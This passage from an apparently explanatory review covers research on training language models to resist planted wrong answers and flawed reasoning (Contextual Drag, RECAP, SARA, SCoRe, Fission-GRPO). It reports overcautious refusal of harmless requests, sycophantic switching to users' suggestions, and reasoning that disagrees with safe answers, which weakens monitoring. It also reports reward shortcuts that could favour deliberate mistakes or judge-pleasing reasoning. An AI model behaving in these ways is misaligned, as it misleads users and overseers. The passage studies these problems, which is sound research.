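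It is less clear how much wrong answers in the conversation harm the best current models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a complete wrong solution to a competition mathematics problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On four sets of problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38. But newer models can still be easy to sway on other tasks. When Shapira and colleagues asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so not every switch was a mistake. The instruction in *Contextual Drag* to check the solution first may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

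### More wrong turns do more harm

Nam and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers in tests of three small open models with two to four billion parameters. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions. Three cover knowledge and logical reasoning: ARC (school science), MMLU-Pro (harder questions in many subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (postgraduate science). The other three, ToMBench, SocialIQA and MotiveBench, cover what people in short stories think, feel or want. The planted error was a wrong option picked at random. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets.

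| Model | Nothing planted | 1 wrong turn | 2 wrong turns | 3 wrong turns | 5 wrong turns | Wrong user suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 41% | 24% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 58% | 48% | 45% | 41% | 38% | 28% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 65% | 59% | 55% | 52% | 49% | 50% |

The first wrong answer does the most harm, but each further one adds to it. When the models fail, they mostly repeat the wrong answer planted in the conversation. GPQA-Diamond questions have three wrong options, so a model unaffected by the planted one would still pick it in about a third of its errors. For Gemma 2, the planted option made up 45% of errors after two turns with a wrong answer and 94% after five. The researchers had picked the option at random, so the model had no particular tendency to choose it beforehand.

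The models' answers also become more uniform. After ten turns with planted wrong answers, a larger Gemma model gave practically the same answer to a question in all 50 attempts. Its answers became almost as uniform when the planted answers were correct, so a user who gets the same reply every time can't take that as a sign that it is right.

Models get stuck in the same way on errors they made themselves. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about videos, giving them more clues at each turn. Models dropped a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after stating it once, but only 23.5% of the time after stating it for four or more turns in a row. Some of this decline reflects difficulty, because models stay wrong longest on the questions that are hardest for them.

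Nam and colleagues checked whether the questions that a model usually got right without a planted error were also the ones it got right with one. They concluded that the link is weak, which is true of GPT-4.1 (correlations of 0.13 and 0.22) and of most of the small models after many wrong turns. But knowing the answer clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73 and 0.70) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52 and 0.74).

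*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems with misleading suggestions and found that the most accurate models were not always the most resistant. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the most accurate without suggestions, but became highly vulnerable when a wrong answer came with a justification written by another model.

### How the training works

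Nam and colleagues trained the same three small models. For each training question, they picked a wrong option at random and put it into the prompt as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier answer. The model's new answer earned one point if correct and none if wrong.

They used these points to train the model with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. A second network, called the critic, predicts how many points the model will earn. The *advantage*, A, is the number of points the answer earns minus this prediction. If the critic predicts 0.3 points, an answer that earns 1 has an advantage of about 0.7, and one that earns nothing has an advantage of about −0.3. Training makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

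To keep a few lucky answers from changing the model too much, PPO limits each update. Let r be the new probability of a word divided by its old probability. The training tries to increase

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" means that any value of r below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and any value above 1.2 counts as 1.2. Once a word in a successful answer has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still brings no further gain in that update.

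A model gets no reward for repeating the planted answer, so it gradually stops doing so. But it can get the reward without finding any fault in that answer, for instance by ruling it out and guessing among the other options.

The researchers trained one set of models on 3,370 ARC questions and another on 2,660 ToMBench questions. They tested the first set on other ARC questions and on two benchmarks not used in its training, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They tested the second on other ToMBench questions and on two benchmarks not used in its training, SocialIQA and MotiveBench. For comparison, they trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning and no planted errors. They also trained versions with DPO, a common preference-training method, with and without planted errors.

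### What the training achieved

The main tests put either three wrong earlier answers or one wrong user suggestion before each question. The table shows average accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning and then after the same method with planted errors.

| Model | Planted in the test | Logical reasoning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Earlier answers | 29%, 46% | 25%, 63% |
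| Gemma 2 | User suggestion | 30%, 45% | 22%, 43% |
| Qwen2.5 | Earlier answers | 39%, 43% | 46%, 63% |
| Qwen2.5 | User suggestion | 13%, 45% | 28%, 58% |
| Qwen3 | Earlier answers | 59%, 58% | 47%, 65% |
| Qwen3 | User suggestion | 63%, 62% | 40%, 61% |

Nam and colleagues report that planting errors improved accuracy by 43% with wrong earlier answers and by 60% with wrong user suggestions, both again relative gains. The second figure matches their results table, where the average rises from 32.6% to 52.2%. With wrong earlier answers, however, the average rises from 40.9% to 56.4%, a gain of 38%.

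The 60% also depends partly on one very low score in the comparison group. Before any training, Qwen2.5 answered 72% of ARC questions correctly when the user suggested a wrong answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning it scored 14%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The same trained model still scored 84% when the conversation contained three earlier wrong answers, so it had not lost its knowledge of school science. Perhaps this training run made it defer to users more. If ordinary training had left the score at 72%, the average gain from planting errors would have been about 46%.

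Some of the improvements are still impressive. The version of Qwen2.5 trained with planted errors answered 92% of the same questions correctly, as many as the untrained model did with nothing planted. On MotiveBench, which neither version had seen in training, Qwen2.5 scored 1% with wrong user suggestions after ordinary training and 62% after training with planted errors. The scoring exaggerates this contrast somewhat, since a story counts only if the model answers all three questions about it correctly.

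On SocialIQA and MotiveBench, the models also had to answer within 8 or 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to reason in writing. The gains there show that a model has stopped copying the wrong answer, but they give little evidence of whether it can find the fault in one.

Training with planted errors did not improve logical reasoning in Qwen3, the strongest of the three models. On ARC, Qwen3 had little room to improve because three wrong earlier answers lowered its accuracy only from 97% to 95%. But on GPQA-Diamond, they lowered it from 41% to 17%, and after the training it was still only 18%. On MMLU-Pro with wrong user suggestions, Qwen3 scored 56.5% after this training, almost four points lower than after ordinary training.

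A likely reason is that the training questions were too easy for Qwen3. It answered more than 90% of ARC questions correctly even with a planted error, so nearly every answer earned the expected point and there was little to learn from. ToMBench was harder, with 41% correct under either kind of planted error, and training helped a great deal there. Gemma 2 improved on both sets, where it had more to learn. On ARC, for example, planted errors had cut its accuracy from 86% to less than 60%. Nam and colleagues did not test this explanation, but training Qwen3 on harder science questions would be an easy way to check it.

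Transfer to MMLU-Pro was generally weak. Qwen2.5 scored 45% with nothing planted and 17% with three wrong earlier answers, and it still scored 17% with those wrong answers after training with planted errors. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and most ARC questions have four, so a model that has only learned to avoid one option gains less on MMLU-Pro. The Qwen2.5 figures may contain a mistake, because each of its four trained versions has the same MMLU-Pro score, to two decimal places, for wrong earlier answers as for wrong user suggestions. This is very unlikely to happen by chance with 12,032 questions.

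The unseen tests contained new questions, but the planted errors were of the two kinds the training targeted. People in the Berlin experiments who practised with one kind of equipment failure often missed another kind, and models could have the same problem. A model might resist a bare wrong answer and still follow a long, persuasive argument for one. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not protect models against every kind of misleading context.

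Planting errors helped with DPO too. The researchers report gains over ordinary DPO of 34% with wrong earlier answers, although their table gives about 26%, and 35% with wrong suggestions. DPO and reinforcement learning worked about equally well for Qwen3, but Gemma 2 gained much more from reinforcement learning.

### Keeping a skill and correcting a failure

As Nam and colleagues point out, a model that has failed on its own may lack the ability to find the right answer. Training it to resist wrong answers in the conversation doesn't give it that ability.

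In a separate test with nothing planted, the model answered a question, read its own answer, and tried again without feedback, up to three times in total. The table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | Planted errors, 1 attempt | Planted errors, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 20.7% | 26.8% | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.8% | 40.9% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
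| Qwen3 | 46.5% | 53.0% | 45.5% | 54.0% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the two Qwen models were only one point better after three attempts with planted errors than with ordinary training, a difference of about two of the 198 questions. On SocialIQA, the differences after three attempts were between zero and two points. DPO with planted errors helped two of the models on GPQA-Diamond but left Qwen3 more than three points worse than ordinary DPO did.

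The scores are probably too high for all the models. They never fall from one attempt to the next, even for the untrained models, which suggests that the researchers counted a question as solved once any attempt was right. If so, a model can raise its score by changing its answer each time, and its score doesn't drop when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Gemma 2 is the exception, because it started lower after training with planted errors but gained almost 21 points over three attempts. It also had an odd result in the main test, where it solved 34% of the GPQA-Diamond questions with three wrong earlier answers in the conversation, compared with 14% on a first attempt with nothing planted. Gemma 2 may have learned to avoid whatever answer came before, since a wrong answer rules out one of the four options and guessing among the other three would give 33%. Alternatively, the earlier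 turns may have shown it how to write its answer in a form that the scoring program could read, since 14% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* describes a way to train a model to do over several turns what it can already do when given all the information in one message. Chen and colleagues test the model both ways with the same information, and train on a conversation only if the model does better with the single message. The reward combines whether the final answer is right with how likely the original model would have been to write that answer after reading everything at once.

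They also had GPT-4o look for the cause of wrong final answers, and it traced more than 70% to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. But they included only problems the model solved more than 70% of the time from a single message. Earlier replies would probably explain a smaller share of the failures on problems that are too hard for the model in any form.

Nam and colleagues did not test how their trained models respond to correct suggestions. The first attempts in the table above show that the training did little damage to the Qwen models when the conversation contained no earlier answer, but they don't show what these models do when their own previous answer was right. The researchers describe no training conversations with a planted correct answer, so the models may have learned to reject every suggestion.

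Including correct answers in the training may not be enough to prevent this. Cheng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft solution, keep it if it was right, and start again if it was wrong. They trained it on 40,000 correct drafts and 40,000 incorrect ones. On one set of competition problems, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft before training. It also became noticeably worse at using correct drafts.

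## Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning written for the model

The wrong answers in Nam and colleagues' training conversations came without reasons. A trainer can also plant a passage of bad reasoning where the model's own reasoning would begin. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first released in October 2025 and revised in August 2026. In their training method, RECAP, the model has to continue from the misleading passage, and its reward depends only on its final answer.

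RECAP is meant to make models safer. A safe model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request is a form of overcorrection, so the experiments tested for it as well as for compliance with harmful requests.

### How much a borrowed beginning matters

Peng and colleagues first tested how strongly the start of the reasoning affects the answer. They used open models that DeepSeek had trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They tested these models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each final answer was safe.

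The researchers took the first 200 words of reasoning from the smallest and least safe model and made larger models continue from there. The largest model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. When the smallest model continued from the largest model's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51%.

The same thing happened in mathematics. On a set of 500 competition problems, starting from good reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 78% to 91%, and starting from poor reasoning lowered the largest model's from 90% to 83%.

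### Unsafe reasoning for harmful requests, refusals for harmless ones

RECAP uses two kinds of planted passage, because if every passage led towards a harmful answer, a model could earn full reward by refusing everything. For harmful requests, the researchers took reasoning from a model with weak safety training, which tends to start working out how to help. For harmless requests, they used reasoning from a model they had fine-tuned until it refused too much.

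One example in the RECAP paper is the question "How to kill a python process?", which means how to stop a computer program. The planted reasoning starts with the claim that the question is unsafe. A model with ordinary training continued that reasoning and refused, while a model trained with RECAP explained how to close the program.

When training includes both kinds of passage, a model that always refuses earns no reward on harmless requests, and one that always complies earns little on harmful ones. But because every planted passage leads toward the wrong response, the model can still succeed by always doing the opposite of what the passage suggests. The main experiments planted no sound reasoning, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could still make good use of it.

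In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did run such a test after similar training in mathematics. Supplying the first 30% of a correct solution raised the trained model's accuracy by 12 points and the original model's by 20 points.

RECAP's training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The researchers planted 500-word passages in half of the harmful and harmless requests, or about 1,000 prompts, and none in the mathematics problems.

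### How the reward reaches the model

In RECAP, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. For harmful requests, a second model rates how safe the final answer is. For harmless ones, a third model gives 1 point for helping, half a point if it is unclear whether the answer helps, and 0 for refusing. A program checks the answers to math problems. The two judging models can make mistakes, so most of RECAP's training relies on scores that are less reliable than checks against a known correct answer.

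Nam and colleagues' method used a critic to predict the reward. RECAP compares the 16 answers with each other instead. If R is the reward for one answer, its advantage is

A = (R − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 answers earn 1 point and 12 earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each good answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each bad one about −0.6. In simplified form, the training then tries to increase the average of

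min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

over every token after position L, where L is the length of the planted passage, or zero if there is none. As before, r is a token's new probability divided by its old one.

The model reads the planted passage, but the sum skips it, just as Wu and colleagues masked their wrong multiplication lines.

The method drops a prompt if all 16 answers get no reward or all of them score well, because there is little to compare. This may be part of why planting flawed reasoning helps. A model that refuses a harmful request every time learns nothing from it, but after 500 words of bad reasoning it may fail in some of its 16 attempts.

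### Results for safety, helpfulness and mathematics

The two main models were DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The comparison models received the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but without planted reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the scores before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after RECAP.

| Test | DSLlama-8B | DSQwen-14B |
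|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 57.8%, 96.8%, 99.7% | 68.7%, 99.0%, 99.0% |
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1%, 79.2%, 98.7% | 49.2%, 80.5%, 98.1% |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 24.4%, 72.9%, 88.8% | 34.4%, 77.6%, 91.7% |
| Safe answers, Fortress (harmful requests written by experts) | 60.8%, 68.9%, 86.8% | 57.9%, 67.9%, 80.2% |
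| Helpful answers, XSTest (harmless requests that sound harmful) | 90.4%, 78.0%, 91.9% | 96.0%, 96.8%, 96.8% |
| Helpful answers, harmless part of Fortress | 90.0%, 82.8%, 91.8% | 95.0%, 95.0%, 97.6% |
| Correct answers, MATH500 | 81.0%, 82.2%, 83.6% | 86.4%, 88.8%, 90.0% |
| Correct answers, AIME 2024 | 70.0%, 66.7%, 70.0% | 86.7%, 86.7%, 86.7% |

RECAP almost eliminated unsafe answers when the test supplied flawed reasoning. The test passages came from a different model than the training passages, so the trained models had not just learned to recognize one model's style. In another experiment, a smaller model did almost equally well whether its training passages came from Qwen or Llama models.

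RECAP left DSLlama-8B less prone to needless refusal than ordinary training did, but mostly by preventing a loss of helpfulness that ordinary training caused. The model's helpfulness on XSTest was 90.4% before either kind of training, 78.0% after ordinary training and 91.9% after RECAP. DSQwen-14B suffered no such loss, and planting made no difference to its XSTest score. The gain for DSLlama-8B was also smaller when the researchers rewarded responses to harmful requests with a simple safe-or-unsafe verdict. The model then scored 89.2% after ordinary training and 95.2% after RECAP.

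Planting flawed reasoning did not harm performance in mathematics. On AIME 2024, DSLlama-8B trained this way outscored the ordinarily trained version by the equivalent of one problem out of 30. Peng and colleagues don't claim that planting caused the small improvements.

Since models did the scoring, the researchers also had three people rate 250 answers to harmful requests. The raters judged 93% safe after RECAP and 82% after ordinary training, almost the same as GPT-4o's figures for those answers.

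### Transfer to ordinary prompts

WildJailbreak and Fortress contain no planted reasoning, and RECAP still beat ordinary training on them by 12 to 18 points. On WildJailbreak, RECAP was behind early in training and pulled ahead later, much like error management training. In this case, the slow start is simply because ordinary training uses only prompts like those in the test.

The researchers also tried five attacks that alter or disguise a request in ways the training did not include. DSLlama-8B gave safe answers 52% to 71% of the time after ordinary training and 79% to 88% after RECAP.

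On WildJailbreak, models trained with RECAP reconsidered their reasoning in 74% of cases, compared with 44% after ordinary training. When the test supplied flawed reasoning, 69% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own text, rather than right where the planted text ended.

Peng and colleagues also compared RECAP with an older method that uses supervised fine-tuning and preference training to teach a model to write a special reset marker and start again. When given flawed reasoning, models trained with that method produced safe answers only 68% of the time, less often than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

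### How much flawed reasoning to plant

To find out how much unsafe reasoning to plant, the researchers trained DSLlama-8B on 2,000 non-mathematical prompts. They planted unsafe reasoning only in harmful requests. The table shows what happened as they planted it in more of those requests.

| Harmful requests with planted reasoning | Safe, flawed reasoning supplied | Safe, WildJailbreak | Safe, Fortress | Helpful, XSTest | Helpful, Fortress |
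|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

Planting flawed reasoning in a quarter of the requests was enough to teach the model to resist it, but brought almost no benefit on ordinary prompts. The model improved noticeably on those only when at least half of the requests contained flawed reasoning. Safety on ordinary prompts was highest at 75%, but the researchers chose 50% for RECAP because it gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness.

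The model did worse on ordinary prompts when every harmful request in training came with planted reasoning than when 75% did, though still better than when none did. Peng and colleagues think it never learned to begin safe reasoning by itself, because training always supplied the beginning. That is plausible, but the drop is only a few points and could be chance, since two versions trained without planted reasoning differed by almost 6 points on WildJailbreak.

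Helpfulness fell steadily as the dose rose from 25% to 100%. In these experiments, the model practised overriding reasoning that was too willing to help, but not reasoning that was too ready to refuse, so the decline shows the effect of a large one-sided dose. The full method plants both kinds of passage and may tolerate a higher dose, but the researchers did not vary it.

Longer passages helped up to a point. Increasing them from 100 to 500 words raised safety on WildJailbreak from 74% to 84%, with a small loss of helpfulness. At 700 words, safety fell to 81% on WildJailbreak but peaked at 86% on Fortress. The decline in helpfulness was clearer, at more than 4 points on both tests. The researchers suggest that the model came to rely too much on the planted text, but the increase in refusals of harmless requests could also mean that it had become too suspicious.

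Planting good reasoning instead of bad had the largest effect. A model that practised with safe passages gave safe answers to only 34% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 63% when nothing was planted and 90% with unsafe passages. DSLlama-8B had scored 24% before any training, so practising with safe passages taught it very little. The planted reasoning was already safe, and the model could earn the reward by continuing it. The experiment didn't test a mixture of safe and unsafe passages, which might teach a model to tell them apart.

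### Adjusting the dose to each problem

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to mathematics. They collected wrong solutions from a small, weak model and had two stronger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, continue from the opening part of each solution. As in RECAP, only the text after the planted passage counted in training. A planted passage may contain no visible mistake, because some solutions go wrong only after the opening part.

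The method adjusts the length of the passage separately for each problem. The model makes 16 attempts, and the share of the wrong solution that it sees next time is

new share = old share + 0.2 × (fraction of attempts that were right − 0.75)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one half. If all 16 attempts succeed, the share grows by 5 percentage points. If only 8 succeed, it shrinks by 5. The problem therefore stays hard enough to teach something as the model improves.

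Across four mathematics tests and one test of general reasoning, average accuracy was 1.9 to 2.6 points higher than after the same training without planted passages. Most of this gain depended on adjusting the length of the passages. For the smaller model, planting passages of a fixed length raised accuracy by only about half a point over ordinary training, adjusting the length for all problems together raised it by about 1 point, and adjusting the length for each problem raised it by 2.6. Kim and colleagues set the length for each problem once, before training, and did hardly better than when they cut every failed solution in half. The benefit may therefore depend on continuing to adjust the length during training.

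The content of the passages also mattered. When Xu and colleagues planted random text, the gain was about 1 point. The gain was about the same when they planted wrong beginnings that the model itself had written before training. So part of the benefit may come from practice at working with a cluttered context, whatever is in it.

Correct passages again did harm, leaving the models about 3 points worse than ordinary training did. This agrees with what Peng and colleagues found for safety.

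The models trained on wrong beginnings also wrote almost twice as much per answer during training, 1,843 tokens on average compared with 974. Longer reasoning often improves accuracy in mathematics, so some of the gain may come from the extra length. With RECAP, DSQwen-14B's answers stayed about as long overall as after ordinary training.

The method did better in a simulated household where a model carries out tasks through text commands. Planting the failed first steps of a weaker model raised the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 80% to 88%.

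### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, a flawed passage replaced the model's entire reasoning. The model had to answer immediately, so it could recover only in the answer itself, without first writing a correction. After RECAP, DSLlama-8B still gave safe answers 98% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary training.

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues examined models' reasoning as well as their answers. They trained two DeepSeek models with RECAP in a smaller setup and gave them flawed reasoning in the test. The 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 99% of the time, but only 58% of its reasoning traces contained even one sentence that recognized the harmful purpose and used this as a reason to refuse or change direction.

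Some of the remaining reasoning was harmless anyway. After accounting for this, the researchers found that the reasoning and the answer disagreed about safety in 29% of cases, nearly always because a safe answer followed unsafe reasoning. They call this "deceptive safety alignment", although a mismatch doesn't show that a model is trying to deceive anyone. The mismatch matters if users can read the reasoning, or if a company relies on it to monitor the model.

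Their own method, SARA, keeps the planted passages and also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × (safety of the reasoning × earliness) + ½ × safety of the answer

Earliness is 1 if the model recognizes the harm in the first sentence of the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't do so in any sentence. If it recognizes the harm after 5 of 20 sentences, earliness is 0.75. In that case, if the reasoning is rated 0.8 for safety and the answer 1, the total reward is 0.8. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is.

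| With flawed reasoning supplied | RECAP, 8B | SARA, 8B | RECAP, 14B | SARA, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recognizes the harm | 57.8% | 75.1% | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| Answer is safe | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Reasoning and answer disagree | 29.1% | 14.7% | 19.5% | 15.3% |

SARA improved the reasoning but made the answers slightly less safe. The model that detected safety-aware sentences in training also scored the test, so Zhou and colleagues rescored the 8B model with two other judges and found an equally large improvement. A more basic worry is that rewarding reasoning may teach a model to write whatever the judge scores highly. The researchers cite earlier work in which this kind of pressure made a model's reasoning less informative about what it was doing.

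They also tested planting directly and got a less favourable result than Peng and colleagues did. When given flawed reasoning at test time, the 8B model trained on RECAP's reward without planted passages gave safe answers 99.8% of the time, so planting could barely improve on that. For the 14B model, planting raised the figure from 92.7% to 99.0%.

Several differences could explain the smaller benefit. The 8B model was newer and already gave safe answers in 88% of these cases before training. Zhou and colleagues also used shorter passages in training and in the test, and had the model write 4 answers per prompt instead of 16.

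On 500 ordinary harmful requests, planting did not make either model's answers safer, and it made their reasoning slightly worse. The share of reasoning that recognized the harm fell from 75% to 71% in the 8B model and from 82% to 76% in the 14B model. With SARA's reward, the drops were larger, from 89% to 73% and from 90% to 80%. Models that often start from somebody else's bad reasoning get less practice at starting well themselves, which is also how Peng and colleagues explained the poor results of the largest dose.

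## Training on the model's own mistakes

The main alternative to planting mistakes is to let the model make its own and train it to recover from them. Training then targets the model's actual weaknesses, but the trainer no longer knows in advance where each mistake is or what should come after it.

### Correcting a program while it drives

The classic example is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). In this method, Ross and colleagues let the program drive, had an expert label the situations it got into, and retrained it after each round. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as answering "Do I agree with the learner's action?" at each step.

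With plain imitation, the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. DAgger does better, which can be shown by comparing a series of drives, each T steps long. The expert steers all of the first drive. The program steers the first step of the second drive, the first two steps of the third, and so on until it steers the whole way. Each drive hands the program one more step than the last, which adds loss only if the program chooses differently from the expert at that step. This happens with an average probability of ε. The expert takes over at the next step, which limits the added loss to at most u. Over T handovers, the total added loss is therefore at most uTε.

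If the program errs once in 1,000 steps and loses 2 points for each error, it loses at most 0.2 points in 100 steps. The program in the earlier example, which never recovered, lost 4.9.

If a mistake is irreversible, however, u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than for plain imitation. The program must also have learned to choose well in the situations its own errors lead to, because ε is measured there.

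Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that only imitated a human player kept falling off even with more recorded laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the program trained only by imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed what to do next to one. With DAgger, the program got stuck during training and learned how to get free.

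A third test, reading handwritten words, is closer to what a language model does. The program identified one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was probably small because a wrong guess changed only a small part of the program's next input.

### Two attempts at the same problem

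A language model usually has no expert to correct every step, but a program can often check its final answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used such a checker to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model attempted a mathematics problem and then received an instruction to correct any error in its solution. The instruction was the same whether the solution was right or wrong.

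Before using reinforcement learning, they tried supervised fine-tuning on solutions the model had written. The table shows results on 500 competition problems and includes their final method, SCoRe. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
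| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training only on successful corrections made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, probably because the first attempt in every example was wrong. Adding examples with a right first attempt solved that problem, but the model then corrected fewer wrong answers, and in one version it corrected none.

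Kumar and colleagues compared the text of the two attempts and found that fine-tuned models often changed little or nothing. If the second solution in a training example repeats much of the first, a model can easily reproduce much of it by copying. When both solutions are right, copying also gives the right answer.

The examples also went out of date. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of solutions from before training, but worse at correcting the solutions it was now writing. So even a model's own errors can stop being representative once training has changed the model.

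Reinforcement learning trains the model on the mistakes it currently makes, but the simplest version also taught it to leave its answers unchanged. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to solve each problem on the first try and then repeat the answer. The second strategy doesn't teach the model to correct mistakes on new problems.

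SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalizes the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. This keeps a supply of ordinary mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

If α is 2, the model gains 2 extra points for correcting a wrong answer and loses 2 for spoiling a right one. Over both attempts, it would get 3 points for being wrong and then right but 2 for being right twice, so the bonus could in principle reward deliberate mistakes. There is no sign that the model learned to make them, because 60.0% of first attempts were right with or without the bonus.

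On 500 problems, the model without SCoRe training corrected 23 wrong answers on its second attempt and changed 79 right answers to wrong ones. With SCoRe training, it corrected 29 and made 7 right answers wrong. The share of wrong first attempts it fixed rose from just under 10% to 14.5%, but most of the improvement between attempts came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

SCoRe did more to increase corrections on programming problems. These tests, which used Gemini 1.0 Pro, also show most clearly that practice with another model's errors can fail to transfer to a model's own. Fine-tuning on pairs and SCoRe gave similar accuracy in repairing another model's programs, 59.8% and 60.6%, up from 47.3% without either kind of training. But when the models revised their own programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4% to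 64.6%.

### Turning failed tool calls into exercises

Much of the newer research is about *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a shop's order database. The model writes a *tool call* that specifies the tool and its inputs. Software runs the call and adds the result or an error message to the model's context.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) that small models often respond to an error message by repeating the same kind of invalid call. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a failed call less likely, but it doesn't teach the model what to do after one. Their method adds practice in responding to failed calls.

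The model first makes eight attempts at each request and learns from comparing their rewards, as in RECAP. A program then picks out the failed calls and adds an error message to each. Calls in the wrong format get a standard message. If a call is well formed but wrong, a second model compares it with the correct call and writes a message like those real software returns. Finally, the first model makes several new attempts from the request, the failed call and the message, and learns from comparing them. Training uses the newest failures first, because older ones may no longer resemble the mistakes the model makes.

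The model therefore makes the errors itself, but the responses to them are artificial. These messages are supposed to help without giving away the answer, and two reviewers judged 96 of 100 acceptable on this point. The standard may be generous, since the paper's example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", states exactly what the model should write.

On BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 46.75% with the new method. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new method raised recovery, meaning success after at least one error, by an average of 5.7 percentage points and success without any error by 1.75 points.

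When Zhang and colleagues replaced the specific messages with a single generic one, accuracy was 44.00%, so more than two-thirds of the 4-point gain depended on informative messages, which real software does not always provide. The extra exercises also increased training updates from 234 to 432. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, though, because ordinary reinforcement learning with 432 updates reached only 41.75%. The best competing method scored 44.88%.

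The checker is still a weakness because it counts a call as failed unless it fully matches the reference call. If a different call would also work, the model may get an error message for it and practise changing a correct call.

### Learning when to go back

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to recover from its own failures. In the paper's method, Pyligent, the model can add a step, finish, or go back to a numbered earlier step. After some training on correct solutions, the model explores other paths while a program checks every step against the rules of the task. It starts exploring near the end of known solutions, where little can go wrong, and gradually moves towards the beginning. Each failed path becomes a training example in which the right action is to return to the point where the path left the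 correct one.

When the model goes back, the software deletes the failed steps from its context. In the main version, it leaves a short note about what went wrong, which helps the model avoid repeating the mistake. This makes recovery easier than in Wu and colleagues' multiplications, where the wrong line stayed in the context.

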